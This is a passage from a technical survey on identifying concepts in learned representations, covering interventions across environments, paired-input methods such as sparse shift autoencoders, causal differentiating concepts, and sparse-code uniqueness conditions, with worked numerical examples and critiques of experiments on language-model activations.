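Ahuja and colleagues assume the least about how the concepts depend on one another. As the previous section explained, when the mixing is polynomial, each unit of a perfect autoencoder is a linear combination of the concepts plus a constant. Ahuja and colleagues require one unit to be constant in the environment where concept i is fixed. That unit would vary if it depended on any other concept, so it must depend on concept i alone. The proof works equally well without a physical intervention, for example by selecting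 photographs with one particular background colour, provided the other concepts still vary in every direction among them. The argument fails if fixing one concept also fixes another.

Under general nonlinear mixing, do-interventions are not enough to recover the concepts even up to a linear map, so Buchholz and colleagues exclude them. Ahuja and colleagues can get approximate recovery in this setting, but only with many do-interventions on each concept.

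With more than two concepts, the nonparametric theorem implicitly requires the learner to know which two environments share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* proves that, for interventions on single concepts, this is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to a relabelling of the concepts, so the interventions are not entirely unknown.

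Buchholz and colleagues tested their theorem by training a network to tell the environments apart. With five or ten concepts and a nonlinear mixing network, the trained network's units reached an MCC between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for a variational autoencoder. The MCC was 0.89 on images of ten balls, where the 20 concepts were the balls' coordinates. That experiment used a million images in total. Every intervention in these experiments shifted the target's mean. The theorem doesn't require such shifts, but the algorithm often failed to find the best solution without them.

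Theory is further along than estimation in this field. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) address finite samples with noisy measurements, but they assume linear mixing with orthogonal concept directions and a known causal graph and intervention targets.

### Why soft interventions leave blends

Suppose farmers sow less grass for their cows but do not stop, so the weight 0.8 in the example falls to 0.4 while the noise stays the same. If we replace the background z₂ with z₂ + cz₁, for any constant c, its weight on the animal becomes 0.8 + c in the original environment and 0.4 + c in the new one. The animal still influences one other concept, and the intervention still changes only that concept's mechanism. Every value of c fits the data equally well.

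A perfect intervention rules this out because the weight must fall to zero, and 0 + c is zero only if c = 0. But a learner that wrongly assumes a soft intervention was perfect will choose c = −0.4 and return z₂ − 0.4z₁. This fits the data perfectly, so the error can't be detected from these environments.

In some models, the graph limits which concepts can be blended. If the background also made photographers use a wide lens, replacing z₂ with z₂ + cz₁ would add an arrow from the animal to the lens, unless the animal already influenced the lens directly. Some theorems therefore leave each concept blended only with its surrounding parents, the parents that also directly cause all of its effects. In linear models with linear mixing, however, soft interventions on single concepts determine which concepts are ancestors of which, but not the full graph.

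Zhang and colleagues show that even the direction of causation can be impossible to identify. In their example, z₁ has variance 1, and z₂ equals z₁ plus noise of variance 1. One intervention raises the mean of z₁ by 1, and another raises the mean of z₂'s noise by 1. If we replace the concepts with z₂ and z₂ − z₁, the first intervention raises only z₂, while the second raises both. The data then look as if the difference causes z₂, with the first intervention acting on z₂ and the second on the difference. Their faithfulness condition excludes such cases by requiring that no linear combination with other concepts can cancel an intervention's effect.

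### Hierarchies in several environments

The previous section showed that support alone can't distinguish a parent and its child from two exclusive concepts, but comparing environments can help. Suppose 10% of pictures contain an animal and 80% of those animals are cows. In one new environment, animals are twice as common, and in another, cows make up 40% of the animals. The table gives the invented figures.

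| Environment | Pictures with an animal | Cows among pictures with an animal | Pictures with a cow | Other animals among pictures without a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2.2% |
| More animals | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Fewer cows among animals | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6.3% |

With the concepts "animal" and "cow", one mechanism changes in each new environment (first two columns of figures). With "cow" and "animal other than a cow", two change (last two columns), even if the arrow between the concepts is reversed. A learner that selects the description with fewer changes would therefore reject the mutually exclusive concepts that an L1 penalty favours.

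It still could not choose between "cow" and "animal other than a cow" as the child of "animal". The second is the parent minus the child, which is the kind of blend that soft interventions permit. A perfect intervention on "cow" would distinguish the two, but it would have to put cows in pictures without animals. The intervention that the best theorems require is therefore logically impossible in a strict hierarchy. Most of these theorems also assume continuous concepts, so they do not cover concepts that are either present or absent.

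### Environments that change several mechanisms

Real environments rarely differ in only one mechanism. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows do-interventions on several concepts at once under linear mixing. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* is more general, allowing interventions to be soft, affect several concepts and have unknown targets.

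To recover the full graph from such environments, the theorem uses higher derivatives of the log density. A second derivative with respect to two different concepts is zero everywhere if they are independent given all the others. This shows which concepts are linked but not which is the cause, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The theorem therefore restricts the mechanisms. In one version, each concept must be a smooth function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. If a concept zᵢ has no effects, it appears in the log density only in the term −(zᵢ − f(parents))²/2σ². The second derivative of the log density in zᵢ is then constant, so all further derivatives are zero, whereas they are generally nonzero for a concept that influences others nonlinearly.

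The environments must change these derivatives in enough independent ways. Identifying two concepts, one of which causes the other, requires at least eight environments, compared with five values of the auxiliary variable for nonlinear ICA with conditional independence. The linear example above can't meet this condition, because every third derivative of a Gaussian log density is zero. The concepts must also have a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which excludes concepts that are exactly zero in most inputs.

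*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) assumes no causal graph. Concepts can depend on each other in any way, as long as the dependence is the same in every domain (the paper's term for an environment). Domains differ only in the scale of each concept, as when brain regions have the same connections in all subjects but different levels of activity. The observed data are x = ADz, where z is the vector of concepts, A is a fixed mixing matrix with full column rank, and D is a diagonal matrix that varies between domains.

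Suppose one domain doubles the animal values in the example. Animal and background still correlate at 0.80, but their sum and difference, which were uncorrelated in the original data, correlate at 0.78. With enough variation in scale across domains, only the correct units keep the same correlations in every domain.

The theorem guarantees recovery up to order and scale, though the sign of a concept can differ between domains if the scalings differ in sign. It requires (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)n/24 suitable domains, which is 5 for two concepts, 715 for ten and about 4.4 million for a hundred. Xu and colleagues stress that this number is sufficient but not necessary, and report that far fewer often work. The assumption about scale is harder to relax. In causal terms, doubling the scale of the animal concept without changing the background changes two mechanisms, since the weight of 0.8 has to fall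 to 0.4. The model also excludes a region where cows roam onto beaches, because the correlation itself changes there.

The proofs have a common core, which Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, make explicit. In their framework, an observed attribute a, such as an environment or an intervention, selects a modulator. The modulator determines the distribution of the concepts c, and the concepts generate the data. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

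log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

which cancels everything that the two attributes share. If two models fit the data equally well, some map between their concepts must preserve all the observed potentials. The remaining question is which maps can do this within the chosen class of models. For linear Gaussian concepts, the potential is the quadratic function from the rank argument.

In the running example, the shared part of the framework guarantees only linear identifiability. Let p(c | a) be proportional to q(c) exp(f(a)·c), where q may contain any dependence. The potentials are then linear in c, apart from constants. If the vectors f(a) − f(a₀) span the concept space, any map that preserves the potentials must be linear plus a constant. Stronger identifiability requires further assumptions on f or q. The framework organises such results, but each one still depends on the assumptions of its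 own model.

Yi and colleagues also ask when models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on new ones. Zhang and colleagues give such a guarantee for unseen combinations of interventions. Each intervention on a concept replaces one factor of the data's density. If p₀ is the original density and p₁ and p₂ are the densities under interventions on two different concepts, the density under both interventions is therefore p₁p₂/p₀. This formula doesn't contain the concepts, so a model whose units blend concepts can still make the right prediction. Accurate prediction of combined interventions, a common test in genomics, is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered the concepts.

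### Recovering only the chosen concepts

One intervention per concept is impractical if the data have thousands of concepts and the user cares about five. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, recover only the chosen ones, using filtered datasets instead of interventions. They assume that each chosen concept is a linear function a·z of some latent representation z of the data, and that the directions a are linearly independent. A base dataset may have any density p(z). To build a dataset for one concept, someone selects examples whose noisy reading of a·z equals a target value b, which gives the density

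p(z) exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²), up to normalisation.

Filtering leaves the concepts dependent. If we select pictures with a lot of grass, we also get more cows. But the log density changes by a term that contains only the selected concept. In the linear example, filtering on the background changes the inverse covariance by a rank-one matrix that gives the direction of the background's row, whereas the perfect intervention on the background gave a difference of rank two.

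With suitably varied filters, n concepts require about n + 2 datasets, including the base dataset, whatever the dimension of z. A dataset may filter on several concepts at once, but for every ordered pair of concepts, at least one dataset must filter on the first and not the second. For example, five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions need about seven datasets instead of roughly a thousand. The method recovers each chosen concept up to order, shift and scale, and leaves the rest of the representation undetermined.

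The guarantee depends on what the filter selects for. If annotators choose pictures of cows partly because the grass makes them easy to recognise, the method will recover a blend of cow and grass. Rajendran and colleagues tested only small synthetic cases that satisfied their assumptions, with two to four chosen concepts in three to eight dimensions. The MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98.

They also applied the framework to LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters, by adding vectors to its activations to make its answers more truthful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method that adds the average difference between true and false answers. The experiment does not test the theorem, because it concerned a single concept, assumed that the model already represents truth linearly, and used matched true and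 false answers to find the direction.

### Interventions on text and network activations

Network activations meet the assumption of a fixed mixing map better than most data. If the weights are frozen and all activations come from the same layer, the map from text to activations is the same in every environment. Linear unmixing could then be the last step of a longer method. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* proposes this use and names deep networks as a possible source of linear mixtures. But the theorem by Roeder and colleagues that it cites for this step relates trained networks only to each other, not to the concepts in the text.

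Interventions are harder to arrange. Suppose the concepts are the topic and sentiment of reviews, and hotel reviews are mostly positive. The mechanism for sentiment is the rule that links it to topic across the corpus. Editing one review can change its sentiment but leaves this rule unchanged. The edited review and its original form a pair, to which other theorems apply. One could create a perfect intervention by flipping a coin for every review and rewriting it as positive or negative accordingly. Making every review positive would be a do-intervention, which the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues excludes.

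Even then, a rewrite may change several mechanisms. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" changes the sentiment and also the first letter. The change of letter is harmless if word choice still follows from sentiment in the usual way. But an editor who always writes "terrible" also changes the mechanism for word choice, because ordinary negative reviews use many different words. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole review would vary the wording, but might also change its length or formality. Squires and colleagues describe a statistical test for whether an intervention changes only one mechanism, as they assume. In a linear model, an edit that changes the inverse covariance of the activations by a matrix of rank 30 has changed at least 15 mechanisms.

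Adding a steering vector to the activations can't replace editing the text, because it requires a direction for the concept, which is what the method is supposed to find.

The largest mismatch is the number of concepts. Theorems that guarantee recovery of all the concepts require at least as many observed dimensions as concepts, because the mixing map must be invertible on its range. If a layer has more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concept values can produce the same activation, and no encoder can distinguish them. If few concepts are active at once, the combinations that occur may still be distinguishable, but the theorems do not cover this case because they assume that concepts vary continuously in all directions.

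Interventions can still provide some information in the linear case. If a concept influences no others and an intervention changes only the variance of its noise, the covariance of the activations changes by a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of the concept's direction, however many other concepts share the layer. If the concept does influence others, the matrix instead gives a mixed direction, the concept's own plus those of the concepts it influences, weighted by its effects on them. This method finds the vector that the concept adds to the activation, but not the concept's value on a given input.

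The approach of Rajendran and colleagues does not require counting all the concepts, since only the chosen ones need linearly independent directions. However, it assumes that each chosen concept is a linear function of the representation, up to independent noise in the filter. In a crowded layer, a linear reading of "cow" also picks up interference from other concepts whose directions overlap with it. If one of them is "grass", the interference is correlated with "cow" itself, and the filtered data no longer have the form the theorem requires.

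## Identification from pairs of inputs that differ in few concepts

Editing a single review produces two texts that are almost identical apart from the edit, though this is not an intervention in the sense of the previous section. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels what the texts share and leaves only the effect of what changed.

Two concepts can be strongly correlated across inputs and still change separately within pairs. Polite emails are usually formal, for example, but an editor can make one less polite without changing its formality. Methods based on pairs assume that some concepts stay fixed in each pair, and many look for units that describe the changes with as few nonzero values as possible.

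### Four difference vectors

Suppose politeness z₁ and formality z₂ have graded values, and the activation is x = z₁(1, 0.5) + z₂(0.5, 1). Someone edits four emails, with these invented results:

| Edit | Concepts before | Concepts after | Change in concepts | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less polite | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |
| More polite | (−3, −2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
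| Less formal | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| More formal | (−2, −2) | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Across the eight emails, politeness and formality correlate at 0.91. The learner receives only the last column and must write each difference as a combination of two directions. With the true directions, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each difference needs one nonzero coefficient, four in total. If only one direction is right, the total is six, and if neither is, it is eight. The dictionary that gives the sparsest combinations is therefore the true one, up to the order, sign and length of its directions.

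Adding pairs that change both concepts does not prevent identification as long as each proportion between the two changes occurs less often than separate changes of either concept. If one proportion occurs as often, a dictionary can replace a correct direction with the direction of that joint change without needing more nonzero values. For example, one separate change of each concept and two joint changes in different proportions do not identify the concepts, because a dictionary built from any two of the four differences needs six nonzero values to represent all four.

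When every pair changes both concepts, for example by (1, 1), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (1, 3), the true dictionary needs eight nonzero values, while a dictionary whose directions match any two of the activation differences needs only six. If there are many such pairs and no two change the concepts in the same ratio, every dictionary needs about two nonzero values per pair, so sparsity no longer favours any of them. If both concepts always change by the same amount, all the differences lie on one line and a single merged unit describes them perfectly.

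In an intermediate case, formality sometimes changes alone but politeness never does. The sparsest dictionaries then contain the correct direction for formality. The politeness unit has the correct values, but its direction can include any amount of formality, and the formality unit's values include a compensating amount of politeness.

### Earlier results on pairs and views

The early theorems differ in how much dependence they allow. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of images that share an unknown subset of their factors. Its theorem assumes that the factors are independent, so it does not cover correlated concepts, although the method can still be run on them. Träuble and colleagues tried this kind of supervision on images with correlated factors, and a later section describes their results.

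Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) drop the assumption that the concepts are independent in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*. They let the concepts have an unknown continuous distribution and add the same sparse change to many different inputs. If adding a fixed amount to a concept adds a fixed amount to the units from every starting point, the map from concepts to units must be linear plus a constant. If the change also affects only one concept and only one unit, that concept contributes to that unit alone.

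Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning*, allow concepts to cause one another. Each pair shows the same scene before and after a perfect intervention on one unknown concept. The pair can differ in many concepts, because the intervention also changes the concepts that this one affects. In the previous section's linear example, where z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e₂, raising z₁ by 1 raises z₂ by 0.8. The noise terms of the other concepts stay fixed. A method that looked only for sparse changes would therefore choose a direction for z₁ that includes 0.8 of the direction for z₂, and would return a multiple of the noise e₂ as the second concept. Brehmer and colleagues avoid this by learning the causal mechanisms along with the concepts.

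Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, treat the members of a pair as views that may each depend on only some of the concepts. A photograph may show an animal and its background, for example, while its caption mentions only the animal. One encoder reads the photograph and another the caption, and training minimises

(average distance between their outputs) − (entropy of each output).

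The first term forces the photograph's encoder to discard the background, because the caption's encoder has no access to it. The second term stops both encoders from giving every input the same output. The theorem guarantees that the outputs equal the shared concepts up to a smooth invertible map, even if the concepts depend on each other causally.

Comparing views recovers the shared concepts as a block, so two concepts that every view shares can stay mixed. More views give smaller blocks. In an example from Yao and colleagues, four views of six concepts all share two of the concepts, and comparing the views cannot separate those two. Concepts that appear in only one view can sometimes be recovered too, but only if they are independent of the others.

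Maximising entropy on a cube makes the outputs independent, which would normally bring back the problem with factorised priors. When there are several blocks to separate, Yao and colleagues therefore measure entropy only after passing the units through an additional learned function, so the units themselves can be dependent. But their theorem assumes a density that is positive almost everywhere on the product of the concepts' ranges, which amounts to a factorised support and excludes strict hierarchies. The assumption would fail if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, and the photograph's encoder could then encode the background instead of the animal and still match the caption.

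### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the idea to language models. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes as input the difference Δx between the activations of two texts, and computes

u = Wₑ(Δx − b_d) + bₑ,  Δx̂ = W_d u + b_d.

Omitting the ReLU lets a unit be negative when a concept decreases. Training minimises the average of ‖Δx − Δx̂‖² subject to a limit β on the average number of nonzero units. After training, the columns of W_d are steering vectors, which a user can add to activations to change the model's behaviour.

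Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. Proposition 1 says that a perfect autoencoder with |V| units recovers the changes up to an invertible linear blend, even without the sparsity limit. It needs three assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts, x = Az.
- The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V cannot contain more concepts than the layer has dimensions.
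- The changes that occur span all |V| dimensions.

The second assumption covers only the concepts that change. A layer may therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the rest stay fixed within each pair. Most of the theorems on interventions do not apply to such layers.

Proposition 2 adds the sparsity limit and guarantees recovery up to permutation and scaling. It requires β to equal the true average number of concepts that change per pair, as well as two conditions on the pairs:

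- For any two concepts j and k in V, some pairs change j and leave k fixed, and some do the opposite.
- When a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes have a joint density, so no exact proportion between them has positive probability.

The proof combines these conditions as follows:

1. By Proposition 1, each unit is a weighted sum of concept changes.
2. Because the sizes vary continuously, the terms of this sum almost never cancel. A unit is therefore nonzero whenever any of its concepts changes.
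3. The blend is invertible, so one can match each unit to a different concept that it contains. The unit is then nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes.
4. The limit β leaves no room for additional activity, so the unit must be zero whenever its matched concept stays fixed.
5. If the unit contained a second concept, that concept could never change while the first stayed fixed, which contradicts the condition on pairs.

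No concept has to change on its own. With three concepts, pairs that each change exactly two are enough, provided all three combinations occur. The concepts can be correlated in any way across inputs. However, the theorem is about changes in concepts between paired inputs, so it does not guarantee that a unit gives a concept's value for a single text.

The theorem measures sparsity by the number of nonzero units, which has no useful gradient, so in training Joshi and colleagues instead limit the sum of absolute unit values and fix the length of each direction. In the example with four emails, the result is the same, because each difference lies along a true direction and any other dictionary would give a larger sum.

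The practical method can mix directions when the changes are correlated, even if the pairs meet both conditions of the theorem. Suppose two concepts have orthogonal directions a and b, and pairs in which both concepts rise or both fall by 1 are twice as common as pairs in which only the second changes by 1. Tilting b 19 degrees towards a lowers the penalty on each joint change from 2 to 1.71 but raises it on each separate change from 1 to 1.41. For every two joint changes and one separate change, the total penalty falls from 5 to 4.83.

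### Random pairs

Joshi and colleagues suggest that one can make pairs by drawing two texts at random from a dataset. The theorem rarely covers such pairs. If concepts have graded values, two random texts differ at least slightly in all of them, so no concept stays fixed while another changes. If concepts are either present or absent, many stay fixed, but the changes have only a few possible sizes, so the density condition fails.

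The photographs of cows and camels illustrate this effect on correlated concepts. The table gives the share of random pairs in which each concept differs when both concepts are balanced.

| What changes | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 25% | 9% |
| Background only | 25% | 9% |
| Both, between cow on grass and camel on sand | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Both, between cow on sand and camel on grass | 12.5% | 0.5% |
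| Neither | 25% | 41% |

At a correlation of 0.80, the true dictionary uses an average of 1.00 nonzero values per pair. A dictionary with one direction for the animal and another for the change from camel on sand to cow on grass uses 0.69. This second dictionary also reconstructs every difference perfectly and stays below the limit β, so the SSAE objective does not favor the true dictionary. For balanced concepts, the second dictionary uses fewer nonzero values than the true one whenever the correlation exceeds one third.

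In theory, random pairs work for concepts that are absent from most texts and vary in strength when present, except when the concepts form a hierarchy. If "cow" occurs only with "animal", and the strength of "animal" varies, then any random pair that differs in "cow" also differs in "animal". This is the intermediate case in the email example. The direction for "cow" can then include some of "animal", as it does under absorption.

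### The experiments with SSAEs

SSAEs were tested on synthetic differences that satisfy the theorem's conditions, with sizes drawn from a uniform distribution. They reached an MCC of 0.999 for three concepts and 0.993 for ten, of which up to seven changed at once. The same autoencoder without the sparsity limit reached 0.87 and 0.77.

For the tests on language models, Joshi and colleagues took final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Four datasets consist of 100 to 200 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". The others use existing collections of text on truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and professional biographies. The comparison includes Gemma Scope, a published set of ordinary SAEs, several SAEs trained from scratch, and a linear probe with access to the labels. The MCCs for Gemma were:

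| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Best SAE trained from scratch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| English to French or English to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
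| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Chance does not explain the high scores on word pairs. The best of 2,000 random units would correlate at only about 0.28 with a concept in a sample of 150.

The fourth row has by far the largest gap, and Joshi and colleagues describe it as the test with correlated concepts. But each pair in that dataset changes either French or German, never both, which is the easiest case for the method. The two languages are also alternatives, unlike cow and grass. The gap also depends on the language model. With Pythia, the SSAE scored 0.71 on this dataset and a published SAE scored 0.70, though SAEs trained from scratch reached only 0.52 to 0.55.

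The third row contains equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language or both, so it is closer to the problem of joint changes. The paper's four printed examples of joint changes, such as "Duc" and "Duchess", all pair a French masculine word with an English feminine one. If the remaining joint changes do the same and the changes have a fixed size, three dictionaries are equally sparse. In that case, an MCC of 0.89 is better than the theorem predicts, although ordinary SAEs did almost as well.

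In a separate comparison on the four word datasets, the SSAE's MCC was 0.99 when it had exactly as many units as there were changing concepts, and between 0.70 and 0.76 when it had more. Steering was more accurate with the additional units, even though MCC was lower. Joshi and colleagues chose the sparsity limit and learning rate by how well training runs from different random seeds agreed. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, but agreement is only weak evidence that the concepts were recovered.

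Joshi and colleagues also tested steering on text generation. From an SSAE trained on biographies, they took the direction that correlated best with the gender labels and added it to Gemma's activations. Without steering, three continuations of a prompt about the CEO of a startup contained no gendered pronouns. At a strength of 1, all three referred to the CEO as a woman. At a strength of 5, some continuations of other prompts switched to Japanese while still using the word for "she", so the strongest edits changed more than gender. They present these experiments as preliminary evidence and don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general. A later section covers an independent test.

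### Causal differentiating concepts

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses differences in a language model's behaviour instead of ready-made pairs. In its main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters. For medium-income occupations, such as accountants, it outputs "yes" more often for men than for women. Clustering the probability of "yes" gives four classes: high-income occupations, low-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, and women in medium-income occupations. Moving between the last two classes requires changing only the person's gender, while moving from the high-income class to the low-income class requires changing only the occupation.

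The method places a small encoder on top of the language model's activations and trains it with two objectives:

1. A linear classifier must predict the behaviour class from the units.
2. For two classes k and l, the encoder must find an input from each whose units differ by a vector δ̂ₖₗ with one nonzero entry. Across all pairs of classes, these vectors must span every dimension.

If the log probability of each class is a linear function of the concepts, up to a shared constant, the first objective recovers the concepts up to a linear map plus a constant. This requires more classes than concepts. The second objective is meant to remove this linear mixing, assuming that for each concept there are two classes between which only that concept has to change. The theorem does not require the concepts to be independent.

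The proof appears to have a gap. Suppose the boundary between two classes is z₂ = 0, so that inputs at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) lie on opposite sides. If we rotate the units by 45 degrees, these inputs differ in only one unit, so the rotated encoder meets the second objective as well as the correct encoder does. The proof excludes this by requiring every pair of inputs from the two classes to differ in that unit, but the objective as written applies only to the best pair. In training, Goyal and colleagues compare an input with only five from the other class and keep the closest match, which is a stricter test and may be why the method works in practice.

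The two assumptions can also conflict if concepts vary continuously. Suppose one linear function separates the high-income class from men with medium incomes, another separates it from women with medium incomes, and both depend only on occupation. Subtracting one function from the other shows that the boundary between these men and women also depends only on occupation, although it is supposed to depend on gender.

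Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on 20,000 synthetic samples with two or three Gaussian concepts. Its MCC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across linear and nonlinear mixing maps, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for autoencoders without the second objective. They then tested it on 20,000 real biographies with simulated answers to the salary question. The table compares their method with an autoencoder that also predicts the behaviour class.

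| Language model | MCC, with second objective | MCC, without | Disentanglement, with | Disentanglement, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large, but Goyal and colleagues chose the encoder size using disentanglement scores on validation data. Computing these scores requires the true labels, which a user looking for unknown concepts wouldn't have. The experiments also don't vary the correlation between the concepts, so they provide little evidence on whether the method tolerates strong dependence.

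Published SAEs for Llama with 32,000 units did worse at this task. Their disentanglement score was at most 0.76, even when labels were used to pick the most predictive unit for each concept. The comparison favours the new method because it is trained on the behaviour in question, whereas the SAEs are trained to reconstruct all activations.

In a case study without known concepts, Goyal and colleagues grouped harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them. The two resulting units separated the three kinds of prompt along the axes. They interpret the units as harmfulness and topic, based on a plot of the units.

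### Who chooses the changes

People can create pairs by editing texts by hand or with a language model, or they can collect texts that already come in pairs, such as translations. The pairs determine which concepts a method can find. From the differences within pairs, a method cannot detect a concept that never changes or separate two concepts that always change together.

Pairs can even decide between descriptions that are otherwise equally good. Earlier sections showed that "animal" and "cow" are hard to distinguish from the exclusive concepts "cow" and "animal other than a cow". Three kinds of edit are possible: adding a camel to an empty field, adding a cow to an empty field, and replacing a cow with a camel. Each changes the activation along its own line. The sparsest dictionary has one direction for each of the two most common kinds of edit:

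| Most common edits | Resulting units |
|---|---|
| Adding a camel; replacing a cow with a camel | Animal; cow |
| Adding a camel; adding a cow | Animal other than a cow; cow |
| Adding a cow; replacing a cow with a camel | Animal; animal other than a cow |

The method thus returns the concepts that the editors varied, which may not be the ones the network uses. This may be acceptable for steering, since the user often wants to reproduce a particular edit.

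A more serious problem arises when editing one concept also changes a correlated one. Suppose an editor can change the formality of an email alone, but always raises formality by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in politeness. The politeness edits then all lie along a₁ + 0.3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the directions of politeness and formality. An SSAE would return this mixed direction for politeness, and its formality unit would respond to z₂ − 0.3z₁. Reconstruction would be perfect and as sparse as possible, so we could not detect the mistake from the loss or from agreement between training runs. Language models seem likely to make such edits if they learned from text in which politeness and formality are correlated.

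If the amount of added formality varies from edit to edit, a minority of clean edits, meaning those that change only politeness, is enough in theory, because only the clean ones share a line. If the amount is fixed, the clean edits have to outnumber the others. A second editor with different habits can expose the problem, because the two editors' politeness edits will lie along different lines. This shows that at least one editor is also changing something else, but someone still has to judge which edits, if any, are clean.

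## Identification from structure in the mixing map or the code

Some theorems restrict either the code (which concepts are active together) or the mixing map (how each concept changes the data), and leave the distribution of the concepts mostly free. They need neither edited pairs nor several environments. Restrictions on the code suit sparse autoencoders because they can allow more concepts than dimensions. Most restrictions on the mixing map come from work on images.

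### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the concept directions, which are the columns of a matrix A, and want to find the concept values z behind an activation x = Az. If there are more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many vectors z give the same x, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. The spark of A is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If at most m concepts are active in any input and the spark is greater than 2m, then x determines z.

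To prove uniqueness, suppose z and z′ each have at most m nonzero values and give the same activation. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero values. Any 2m columns of A are linearly independent, so z − z′ must be zero. This argument applies to each input separately, so it holds even when the concepts are statistically dependent.

For example, suppose three concepts in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two directions are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. That is enough to identify the active concept if only one is active at a time. If two can be active, an input with the third concept alone at strength 1 is the same vector as an input with the first two at strength 1.

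Superposition alone does not violate the condition. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, however many concepts there are, so codes with up to 384 active concepts can be unique. Linear dependence among a few directions is a bigger problem. If the directions for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" formed an exact parallelogram, as in the word analogy, those four would be linearly dependent. The spark would then be at most 4, so the condition could guarantee unique codes only for inputs with one active concept.

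Checking the spark of a real dictionary is infeasible. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, it would require testing more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 columns. An easily computed lower bound on the spark is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. But μ is at least 0.0325 for any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, so this bound cannot certify uniqueness for more than 15 active concepts.

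Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend the known-dictionary result to trained classifiers. In their model, an unknown nonlinear map turns the concepts z into an input, and the label depends on the concepts only through a compressed version A\*z. They prove that if a network with enough dimensions predicts the label probabilities perfectly, the part of its activation that affects the prediction equals Az, where A has the same null space as A\*. If A\* has a spark above 2m, so does A. The concepts can have any joint distribution as long as at most m are active at once. However, recovering the concept values with this theorem requires already knowing A.

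A second theorem by Zhou and Klindt recovers each concept in its own unit but restricts the dependence between concepts much more. It assumes that the concepts are independent given the label, that there are as many units as concepts, and that the network keeps its activations non-negative and small. Under a third theorem, the best encoder is generally nonlinear if the layer has fewer dimensions than the labels require. The proof assumes that the concept values fill a region of concept space, so it does not cover sparse concepts.

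### Which concepts must occur together

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the codes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as one case of a general problem. Their latent concept generative model consists of a distribution over concepts and a mixing rule, possibly random, that turns concepts into activations. Under their conditions, if two models in a class fit the data equally well, some map turns the concepts of one into those of the other. This map must keep both the distribution and the mixing rule within those the class allows. The concepts are identifiable if only harmless maps, such as reordering the concepts, meet both requirements.

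In linear ICA, every invertible linear map passes the mixing test, so independence is needed to rule out blends. Squires and Ravikumar, adapting a 2006 theorem by Aharon and colleagues, show that only reordering and rescaling pass the test when the concepts are m-sparse and the mixing is linear with a spark above 2m. Independence is then unnecessary, but the distribution must have full support on the m-sparse vectors, so every set of m concepts must occur. With 4,096 concepts and 40 active at a time, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets. The ordinary SAE model assumes neither the spark condition nor full support, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

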